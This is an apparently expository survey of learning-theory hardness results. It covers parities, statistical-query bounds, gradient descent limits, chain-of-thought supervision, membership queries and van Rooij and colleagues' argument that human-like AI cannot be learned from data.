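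All these learners fail on parities. Suppose the oracle returns 0 for every query about the correlation between the target and some function h. This answer is allowed unless the true correlation exceeds τ in absolute value. The squares of h's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation that large. Each answer therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² of the N parities, and the learner needs about Nτ² queries to eliminate nearly all of them. Other kinds of query don't help, because when labels are ±1, any query splits into a part that doesn't involve the label and a correlation with it.

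With a tolerance of 0.001, finding 10 relevant bits out of 100 takes about 17 million queries. If any subset of the 100 bits could be relevant, there are 2^100 candidates and the search takes about 10^24 queries. Blum notes that the exponential bound holds even if the learner only has to predict slightly better than chance.

The general version of this argument uses the statistical query dimension, the largest number N such that the class contains N rules whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/N in absolute value. Reyzin gives the resulting lower bound of (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries, which Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst and others proved in 1994. Parities on n bits have a VC dimension of n but a statistical query dimension of 2^n, so a class can be learnable from few examples and still require exponentially many statistical queries. Small decision trees are also hard to learn in this model, because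 a tree with n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of any log n of the n bits, and the number of ways to choose those bits grows faster than any polynomial in n.

### Where gradient descent departs from the model

Gradient descent resembles a statistical query learner, which receives approximate averages over all inputs from an oracle, because each step uses the average of a function over a batch of examples. But the error in a batch average is random, while the error in the oracle's answer can be whichever one best hides the target. A small batch can also reveal far more than the oracle's answer. With one example per step, the gradient may encode the entire example.

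Abbe and Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that for any problem some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, gradient descent on one example at a time, starting from suitable weights, can train a network of polynomial size to nearly the same accuracy. The starting weights do not depend on the target, but they are far from random, because they make the network work like a computer, with some weights serving as memory. Each training step stores information about the current example in those weights, and the network then carries out the next steps of the algorithm it imitates. For parities, that algorithm can be Gaussian elimination.

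The imitation still works with small errors in the weights, but it fails when each step averages over all inputs and adds a little noise. Abbe and Sandon proved that, for large n, this version of gradient descent cannot learn parities on n bits with accuracy above ½ + 2^(−n/10). The result applies to every network of polynomial size and every choice of starting weights. It holds even with almost 2^(n/10) steps and noise with a variance as small as 2^(−n/10), as long as the learning rate and the gradients stay below 2^(n/10).

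Most training falls between these extremes. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the computer rounds each gradient. If b × ρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, it can do no more than a statistical query learner. For instance, if the computer rounds gradients to multiples of 1/65,536, any batch of up to 8,191 examples meets the first condition. With 100-bit inputs, meeting the second would require far more than 20 billion examples per batch.

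The statistical query bounds therefore do not prove that gradient descent with ordinary batches must fail on parities. The imitation result does not suggest that ordinary training will succeed either, since nobody starts training from weights that encode Gaussian elimination.

### Ordinary networks and a single fixed parity

Statistical query bounds also don't rule out learning any single fixed target, because a learner could output that rule without making any queries. Yet ordinary networks fail even on the parity of all n bits, which is a single known rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this failure for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can represent a parity on k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But if training starts from normally distributed weights and adds a little random noise at every step, the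 network's correlation with the parity almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18), unless the number of steps or units is exponential in k.

In the proof, Shoshani and Shamir showed that a threshold unit with random weights has an average squared correlation below 6e^(−k/4) with a parity on k bits. The gradient is therefore tiny at nearly every point, and the weights move almost at random. The theorem uses a simplified loss that rewards correlation with the target. Its constants are so large that, for a network with 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it covers only parities on about 1,500 bits or more. In the experiments, training failed at around 30 bits, so the difficulty starts at much smaller sizes.

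Whether gradient descent learns the full parity can depend heavily on the starting weights. If all of a unit's weights have the same size, its correlation with the full parity can be on the order of 1/√n, which is easy to detect. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that networks whose weights start at random values of +1 or −1 can learn the full parity efficiently. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those starting weights makes the same training fail.

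### Small networks as targets

Targets with real-valued inputs can also be hard to learn. In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) proved an exponential statistical query lower bound for targets that a network with one hidden layer can represent. The bound holds for many smooth input distributions, including the Gaussian. Each target adds up a hidden subset of the n inputs and applies a function that rises and falls repeatedly as the sum grows. A parity does the same with whole-number sums, alternating between odd and even.

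Two targets that use very different subsets of the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. The sum of the inputs they share is little help in predicting either output, because the remaining inputs spread each total over several periods of the wave. The number of hidden units needed to build the wave grows roughly as s√n, where s measures how sharply the units respond. Suppose a learner can query only averages over the data, each no more accurate than an average over about s²n random examples. It then needs a number of queries exponential in n to do noticeably better than always giving the same answer. This bound assumes that the queries change smoothly with the input, as the gradients in ordinary training do. It applies to any network the learner trains, and it still holds if the target's weights change slightly.

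Song and colleagues also tested this with 50,000 training examples, 50 to 200 inputs and networks with one, two or four hidden layers. They tried several learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. Once s√n exceeded about 5, the networks did no better than giving the same answer for every example.

Later papers strengthened the theory for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) proved a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, which applies to learners that use only correlations with the label. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proved that with two hidden layers, even learners that can make general statistical queries need more than polynomially many.

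### Progress before the error drops

If only a few bits matter, gradient descent can find them. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. They tried 15 configurations, including ordinary ReLU networks and networks with a single unusual unit, and used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of settings, there was a learning rate at which at least 20 percent of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also learned the parities, but needed batches of at least 16.

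The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number of bits that matter. This is close to the statistical query limit, which is on the order of n^k for fixed k. The growth became steeper on larger problems.

In most runs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not searching at random until it happened to find a solution, although the pattern looks that way. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, yet in a million runs none finished much earlier than the typical time. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times, even when they used different examples.

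From the first step, the gradient contains a weak signal about which bits are relevant. For the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄, the gradient for the weight on bit 1 depends on the average of x₁ × x₁x₂x₃x₄, which equals x₂x₃x₄, over the inputs that activate the unit. For the irrelevant bit 5, the product is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. Threshold units usually correlate more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. With 29 bits and a unit whose weights are all equal, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.0028 for each relevant weight and 0.0003 for each irrelevant one. Averaging over roughly a million examples would show the difference in a single step, while small batches accumulate it gradually.

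Barak and colleagues observed this accumulation by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The largest change grew steadily while the error stayed flat. They also proved that a simplified network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49 percent when at least three bits matter and n is large.

### Exchanging data, width and training time

A network can compensate for having few examples by having more hidden units or training for longer. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, expressed this as a lower bound. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of training steps and τ the error in each gradient, which random examples can achieve if there are about 1/τ² of them. For some parity on k of n bits, training succeeds with probability greater than δ only if

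r × T × (1/τ²) > ½ × δ × (number of possible parities).

For 10 relevant bits out of 100 and δ = ½, the right-hand side is about 4.3 × 10^12. A network with 10,000 weights that trains for 1,000 steps would need about 430,000 examples. With a million weights and a million steps, the bound requires only about five examples, fewer than the 44 needed to identify the rule. So the bound does not rule out a large network learning the 10-bit parity, but it does rule out learning parities with polynomial resources when the number of relevant bits keeps growing with n.

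Edelman and colleagues also proved that a wider network can learn from fewer examples if each hidden unit starts with connections to only a few inputs. Suppose each unit starts connected to s of the n inputs, chosen at random, where s is smaller than the number of relevant bits, k. A few units will by chance connect only to relevant bits, and these need less data to find the rest. A width of about (n/k)^s makes such units likely, and about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples are then enough. Ignoring constant factors, which may be large, 100 units would need ten million examples to learn the 10-bit parity, while a million units would need only a thousand.

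In experiments with 50 runs per setting, wider networks also succeeded with fewer examples. Extra width helps less when examples are unlimited. Barak and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, widening the network no longer reduced the number of steps needed to learn a three-bit parity. When they trained networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples, some first memorized the set and learned the actual rule only much later.

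*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes both extremes of the trade-off between the number of hidden units and gradient precision. A network with k × (n choose k − 1) hidden units can identify any parity of k out of n bits from a single round of gradient measurements, with an error tolerance that doesn't shrink as n grows. For three bits out of 100, that is 14,850 units. A single unit can also do it in one round, but only if the gradients are measured precisely enough to show a much smaller difference.

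### Staircases and leaps

Some rules that depend on many bits are much easier to learn than a parity on the same bits. Compare these two targets, where each x is +1 or −1:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁x₂x₃x₄

x₁ correlates with the first target on its own, so gradient descent finds it quickly. Once the network's output depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ provides a signal about x₂, because it equals x₂ whenever x₁ is +1. The network can then find x₃ and x₄ in the same way. The second target has no simpler term to learn first, so the network has to find all four bits together.

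Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a number they call the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product adds, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. The first target, known as a staircase, has a leap of 1, and the second has a leap of 4.

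Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network trained on a fresh example at every step needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L on n input bits, or about n steps if L is 1. With 100 input bits, that is about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the four-bit product, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and it allows rare exceptions where the target's terms have special coefficients. They proved a version for certain targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time.

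In one experiment, the target function was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 of 100 input bits. The error fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them, as the network found the first bit and then groups of four, four and five more. Adding easier terms to a target can therefore shorten training considerably, even though the target becomes longer. Parity itself can become easy to learn when the examples include the intermediate steps of the calculation. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proved this for one way of training transformers.

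### Searching for a direction

A similar measure applies to targets with continuous inputs. In a single-index model, the input is a list of n numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the label depends only on z, the input's position along one unknown direction. When n is large, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one. When n is 1,000, the correlation between them is typically about 0.03.

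In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) defined the information exponent, p, to measure how weak the initial signal is. As the correlation rises from zero, the loss initially falls in proportion to the correlation raised to the power p. If the label is z³, the exponent is 1, because z³ correlates with z. If the label is z³ − 3z, the exponent is 3, because the subtraction removes that correlation. For n-dimensional inputs, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about n examples when p is 1, slightly more when p is 2, and about n^(p−1) when p is 3 or more. When p is 2 or more, it uses nearly all the examples in the initial search and then converges quickly.

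These results covered a simplified form of gradient descent that rescales the weights after each step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proved the lower bound for standard gradient descent without treating it as a statistical query learner.

A small change in training can avoid the limit. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proved this for training that uses each batch twice. The first step changes the network's output on an example by an amount that depends on the label. The second step multiplies this change by the label again, so the gradient contains powers of the label. When the label is z³ − 3z, its cube does correlate with z, which brings the exponent down to 1. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) also found that repeating data lets gradient descent avoid the limit set by the information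 exponent.

The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation of the labels can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for polynomials it is 2 if the polynomial is even (has the same value at z and −z) and 1 otherwise. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed from n^(p−1) to n^(p/2). The table compares the three methods for the label z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, again leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

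| Training method | Order of growth | Examples for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each example used once | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Each example used once, smoothed loss | n^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Each batch used twice | n | 1,000 |

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) found that the learning rate can also determine which of the two exponents governs training. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extended the positive results to a broad class of targets that depend on several directions. A two-layer network can learn these targets from a number of examples proportional to n, in time proportional to n², which is close to the best possible for any method.

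A large information exponent limits one way of training, and a slightly different way often removes the limit. The same change doesn't help with parities, because their labels are only +1 or −1. Every transformation of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so it can't create a new correlation.

### Do natural tasks resemble parities?

In a parity, the relevant bits carry no information about the label unless all of them are known. Few everyday tasks seem to have this property, apart from artificial ones such as checksums and ciphers. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a linear method using fixed features misclassified only 1.2 percent of handwritten digits. Such methods need on the order of n^k examples to learn parities on k of n bits, so the low error rate suggests that the digits contain plenty of simpler correlations.

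Edelman and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 16 classification tasks on real tables of data. Neural networks often do worse on such tables than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The difference is largest when the answer depends on a few columns and changes abruptly with their values, as it does in sparse parities. Using wider networks and starting units with few connections, which helped with parities, also improved accuracy on these tables, and some of the networks were more accurate than carefully tuned random forests. This suggests that finding the few relevant columns is part of the difficulty in both cases. It doesn't show that the tables contain parities, since starting with few connections may help a network ignore irrelevant columns whatever the rule is.

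Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks such as processing language or writing programs contain subtasks that require a parity-like search. Language models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly as they grow or train for longer, much as a network's error on a parity problem drops after a long plateau, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

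## How different training examples make hard rules learnable

The hardness theorems for ciphers and parities mostly assume that the learner sees random inputs with their final answers. A rule that is hard to learn from such data can become easy if the examples also show intermediate steps, if the learner can choose its own inputs, or if some inputs are more common than others.

### A ten-bit parity in nine steps

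In the earlier example of the parity of 10 bits out of 100, a teacher could write running totals between the input and the answer. The first total is the parity of the first two relevant bits, the second also includes the third relevant bit, and so on up to the ninth, which is the answer. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the totals are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

Each total is the parity of only two earlier entries, so a learner can treat the totals as nine separate problems and look for the right pair in each. The first total has 4,950 possible pairs, and the last has 5,778 because a pair can also include any of the eight earlier totals. The nine problems together have about 48,000 candidate pairs, compared with 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten bits. A wrong pair matches a random example half the time, so 23 worked examples are enough to eliminate every wrong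 pair with 99 percent confidence.

Gaussian elimination can find the parity without these intermediate steps, but ordinary gradient descent needs a signal that shows which bits matter, and that signal is much stronger for a two-bit parity. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate steps help in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They studied parities on half of d input bits and split each one into a tree of two-bit parities. When the training data includes the correct value of every intermediate step, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, can reach any desired error with a number of examples and training steps polynomial in d. Without those values, gradient descent that averages over all inputs needs exponentially many training steps.

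During training, the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. On new inputs it has to use its own earlier steps, so one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. But if the network would get every step right when given the correct earlier ones, it also gets every step right on its own. The final answer can be wrong only on inputs where at least one step would be wrong even when given the correct earlier ones, so its error rate is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. With nine steps and an error rate of 0.5 percent on each, that is at most 4.5 percent.

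Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. A transformer learned the 32-bit problem easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. The tree requires about d/2 extra labels for every example, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number would give a similar advantage.

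### From parities to any fast computation

The same method works for every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size can compute any such function, and a worked example can list the output of every gate. Each gate's output depends on only a few earlier values, so Wies and colleagues' network can learn to compute it.

This includes the pseudorandom functions that no fast algorithm can learn from inputs and answers. The two results are compatible because the intermediate steps reveal the secret key. AES-128, for example, begins by flipping each message bit where the key has a 1. Anyone who sees the message before and after this step can read off the key. The hardness theorem applies only to learners that never see such intermediate values.

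*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that worked examples can teach even linear predictors, which choose the next token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier ones. A linear rule cannot compute a parity in one step. But Malach proved that for any function a program computes in T steps, there is a set of worked examples, each of length polynomial in T, from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate the function. The predictor has separate weights for each position in the sequence. To keep the total error below ε, the learner needs enough examples to bring the error at each position below ε divided by the number of positions.

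Malach defines the length complexity of a task as the number of intermediate tokens a model needs for it. More powerful steps make the chain shorter but harder to learn. For the ten-bit parity, three steps that each combine four entries can replace the nine two-entry steps, but the number of candidates per step rises from about 5,000 to about 4 million. If each step compares a weighted sum with a threshold, a chain can compute any parity on n bits in a number of steps proportional to log n.

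Malach trained a network with 775 million weights to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out the steps. The network had no attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. It got 96.9 percent of 1,000 new products exactly right, the same share as a seven-billion-weight transformer that other researchers had trained on worked arithmetic. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, got 5.3 percent. GPT-4 differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling out the steps in training.

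*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step if it has somewhat more than d² worked examples with d bits each. A fixed part of the network turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which two earlier entries to combine at each step. With bits written as +1 and −1, the gradient contains averages of the step's correct value multiplied by two earlier entries. This product is 1 in every example for the right pair, but for a wrong pair it is +1 about as often as −1, so its average over m examples is on the order of 1/√m.

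The paper also covers training in which the transformer generates its own steps. Early mistakes would then corrupt later steps, so a filter blanks out later steps until the earlier ones become informative. The number of gradient steps equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of relevant bits, so 32 relevant bits take five gradient steps. The loss still compares each generated step with its correct value, so the transformer does not discover the steps by itself.

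In experiments with 32 relevant bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples, a transformer trained on final answers alone never did better than guessing. Transformers trained with teacher forcing or with the filter solved the problem. A transformer that generated its own steps without the filter got better at the early steps but never learned to predict the answer, even though its loss included every correct step.

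### Long chains do not need more examples

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the same rule produces every step, the number of worked examples needed grows slowly with the number of steps in each. A language model fits this condition because it uses the same weights for every token. Suppose the class of possible one-step rules has VC dimension d and each chain has T steps. For a fixed error and confidence, on the order of d × log T worked examples are enough, while a learner that sees only final answers may need on the order of d × T.

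The difference comes from the number of ways the rules can label the examples. The tokens are all 0 or 1, and m worked examples of T steps each contain mT places where the learner sees both the preceding text and the correct next token. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, rules of VC dimension d can label these places in at most (emT/d)^d ways. If the steps are hidden, each input may have up to 2^T different continuations, and the bound grows to (em2^T/d)^d. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of this count, so it grows with T when the steps are hidden but only with log T when they are shown, and for a thousand steps log₂ T is about 10.

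Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later removed the logarithm, proving in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of worked examples needed does not have to depend on T. They also showed that the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class of rules.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, showed that yes/no tokens can be learned from the smallest possible number of examples, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which is also what learning a single step requires. Their method is bagging, in which several rules vote on every token. A single rule that fits all the examples can need the extra factor of log T in the worst case, because it has to be right at every step. With voting, different rules can fail at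 different steps as long as most are right at each one. For 1,000 steps and 99 percent confidence, 18 rules are enough. The examples counted in these theorems are whole worked examples, and longer ones contain more labels.

Including the steps can also reduce computing time, even when it only slightly reduces the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues considered linear threshold rules that read the last d bits and produce the next one. About d² final answers are enough to determine such a rule well enough, however long the chain is. If the examples include the steps, a learner can find a rule that fits them in polynomial time using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. If the examples include only the answers, and cryptographic assumptions such as the security of RSA hold, no polynomial-time learner can succeed on all these rules, even one allowed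 to output some other kind of rule.

### Letting the learner ask questions

Valiant's 1984 paper already allowed the learner to choose an input and ask for its label, a request now called a membership query. Membership queries make parities trivial to learn. To find the ten relevant bits out of 100, the learner can query each of the 100 inputs that contain a single 1. The label is "odd" exactly when the bit set to 1 is relevant.

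Questions also help with other rules that depend on only k of n bits. The learner finds two inputs with different labels, takes one of them, flips half of the bits where it differs from the other, and asks for the new input's label. That label differs from one of the two original labels, so the learner keeps the new input and the original with the opposite label, and repeats until the two inputs differ in a single bit, which must be relevant. If the original inputs differed in 50 bits, six questions are enough. According to Servedio, this approach learns all such rules in time polynomial in n and 2^k. No known method that learns from random examples under every distribution is faster than about n^k.

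Finite automata are the classic case of a class that becomes learnable when the learner can ask questions. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in one of certain states. There are few enough automata of a given size that learning one doesn't require many examples. For automata with 20 states that read strings of 0s and 1s, the finite-class formula gives 2,766 examples for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. But Worrell notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can learn all finite automata from such examples.

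With membership queries, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 learns them in polynomial time. It uses the fact that two beginnings of a string must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both gives different answers. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The learner asks about three beginnings, each with two endings:

| Beginning | With nothing added | With 1 added |
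|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |

The three rows differ, so the automaton has at least three states. The learner asks about 111 and 1111 to find out where the automaton goes from the third state after another 1. The answers are "yes" and "no", as in the first row, so the learner concludes that the automaton returns to its first state. The learner works out the other moves with similar questions.

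The learner then checks its automaton against random examples. If the automaton misclassifies one, the learner asks further questions about that string and finds a new state. For a target with 20 states, this can happen at most 19 times. About 150 random examples per check are enough for the accuracy and confidence above.

Choosing the inputs does not help an algorithm learn pseudorandom functions, which still look random to it. Someone must also be able to supply the output for each chosen input. A scientist can often do this by running an experiment, but training on a fixed collection of text provides no way to get what its writers would have written in another situation.

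### Making ones rare

Changing how often each input occurs can also reveal which bits a parity depends on. If each bit is 1 only 5 percent of the time instead of half the time, most inputs have few 1s among the relevant bits, and one more 1 often changes the answer from even to odd.

When 5 percent of bits are ones, and ones are written as −1 and zeros as +1, the average value of a bit is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Multiplying the parity by one of its ten bits cancels that bit and leaves a product of nine, whose average is 0.9^9, or 0.387. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of eleven, whose average is 0.9^11, or 0.314. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,600 examples are enough to tell which average each of the 100 bits gives, with 99 percent confidence. If zeros and ones are equally likely, finding the relevant bits from a gradient takes around 10^13 examples.

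The advantage remains as the number of relevant bits, k, grows. If each bit is 1 with probability 1/(2k), the difference between the averages is about 0.74/k, so the number of examples needed grows only as k² times the logarithm of the total number of bits.

Biased examples alone may not teach a network the whole parity. When each bit is 1 only 5 percent of the time, about 99 percent of inputs have at most two 1s among the ten relevant bits. A network that handles only those cases would be wrong on about 1 percent of the biased inputs but could still fail on unbiased ones. Training can solve this with a curriculum, a planned order of examples that starts with biased inputs and then switches to unbiased ones. In 2023, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved that sequences of differently biased inputs can greatly reduce the computing time gradient descent needs to learn parities. Changing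 the inputs doesn't help a fast learner predict a pseudorandom function, because such a function is unpredictable to fast learners even when they choose the inputs themselves.

### When correct labels are hard to produce

For some problems, even correct final answers are hard to produce. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that any fast program that generates labeled examples of an NP-hard problem covers only an easier part of the problem. Their theorem assumes that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. For a 3-SAT puzzle, a solution is a short proof that the answer is "yes", but if NP and coNP differ, some puzzles without a solution have no short proof that none exists.

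Suppose a fast program flips coins to generate puzzles and always labels them correctly. Whenever it produces a puzzle labeled "no", the record of its coin flips is a short proof of that label, because anyone can rerun the program with the same flips and get the same result. If the program could produce every puzzle, every "no" would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. So the program must never produce some puzzles. The puzzles it does produce form an easier problem, in which both answers always have short proofs.

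For example, a program might choose a solution and then write conditions that the solution satisfies, and create unsolvable puzzles by inserting a known type of contradiction. A network could then score well by learning to recognize that type of contradiction. Yehuda and colleagues found a similar problem in a case study on database queries, where the task was to decide whether the results of one query always include those of another. Common ways of generating the data produced biased examples, which led people to overestimate their models' accuracy.

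Yehuda and colleagues prove that a fast generator of examples for a computationally hard problem misses some cases. They also suggest that methods which need a dense, uniform sample of such a problem cannot solve it, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because the missed cases may be rare or unimportant in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to slow generators such as exhaustive search, which can label small puzzles correctly.

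Labeled examples of some hard functions are easy to produce. The attacker in Kearns and Valiant's proof does it by encrypting known messages. Worrell's version uses cube roots in arithmetic modulo N, where N is the product of two suitable secret primes. Anyone can choose a root first and cube it. If N is 55, cubing 7 gives 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55, so the example is "the cube root of 13 is 7". But this doesn't produce the steps that lead from 13 to 7. Those steps would raise 13 to a secret power, and anyone who knew that power could compute every root.

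### Finding the steps through rewards

A model can also try to find useful steps by itself, through reinforcement learning in which a program checks its answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this process uses the same information as any learner that sees only questions and answers, so Joshi and colleagues' hardness theorem applies to it. Unless the cryptographic assumptions fail, a model that starts without relevant knowledge cannot learn all the iterated threshold rules this way in polynomial time.

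Suppose a model learning parity guesses which ten of 100 bits matter, writes out their running totals and receives a reward if the last total matches the answer. A guess with nine correct bits is rewarded no more often than a guess with none, so the rewards give no sign of progress until the model happens to choose the correct set out of 1.7 × 10^13. If a teacher also checked the first total, which adds two bits, the model would have to search only 4,950 pairs to get that total right.

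Rewards are far more useful when the model already succeeds sometimes. If one chain in a hundred is correct, 100 attempts produce one correct chain on average, and training can build on it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format, without worked solutions at that stage. Its accuracy on a US mathematics competition for high-school students rose from about 16 percent before the rewards began to above 70 percent. The starting model had already learned from a large body of text, including solutions written by people.

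## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

The hardness theorems so far mostly concern artificial rules, such as ciphers and parities. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses a hardness theorem to claim to prove that no feasible method can produce human-like AI by learning from examples of human behavior. The proof does establish a limit on learners that must work for every source of data, but human behavior is only one such source, and the proof uses no facts about it.

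### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that some program behaves like a person. They ask whether machine learning could find such a program in a feasible time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw random examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

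A string of n bits describes each situation, s, and another string of bits describes each behavior. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation s. Ingenia's computer has room for a program of at most K bits. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program within that limit for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

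for random situations s from D. The method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behavior at random, so A has to beat chance by at least ε(n). In PAC learning, ε and δ are the largest failures a user will tolerate, but here they are the smallest successes that count. Both may shrink as situations get longer, as long as they eventually stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

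Suppose a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are two possible behaviors, only one of them is human-like, and both ε(n) and δ(n) are 1/n. Random choice is right half the time, so Ingenia's program has to be right at least 50.1 percent of the time, and the method has to produce such a program in only one attempt out of 1,000. If both functions are 1/n², 50.0001 percent and one success in a million attempts are enough. Requiring so little strengthens the argument, because a method that can't do even this well can't closely reproduce human behavior.

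### From Perfect-vs-Chance to the Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behavior. It comes from a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Someone supplies random examples, each an n-bit input with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two statements is true:

- Some fast program of at most k bits always gives the correct label.
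- Every program of at most k bits gives the correct label with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If n is 1,000 and c is 1/2, a program in the second case beats guessing by less than one in three billion. Hirahara proved that deciding which of the two statements is true is NP-hard, even though the cases are so far apart. The proof uses random choices, so a fast randomized algorithm for the problem would make RP equal to NP.

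Now suppose that some method M solved AI-by-Learning quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to solve Perfect-vs-Chance with it:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviors, set K equal to k, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat these two steps many times and keep the program with the highest score.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

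In the example with 1,000-bit situations, M may succeed only once in a thousand runs, so about 4,600 runs give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. By Hoeffding's inequality, 27 million fresh examples per run are enough to tell an accuracy of 50.1 percent from one of 50 percent. These numbers are large, but they grow only polynomially with n.

If a perfect program exists, M will probably find a program that passes the test. If none exists, no program of k bits is likely to pass. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so M can't exist unless RP equals NP. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

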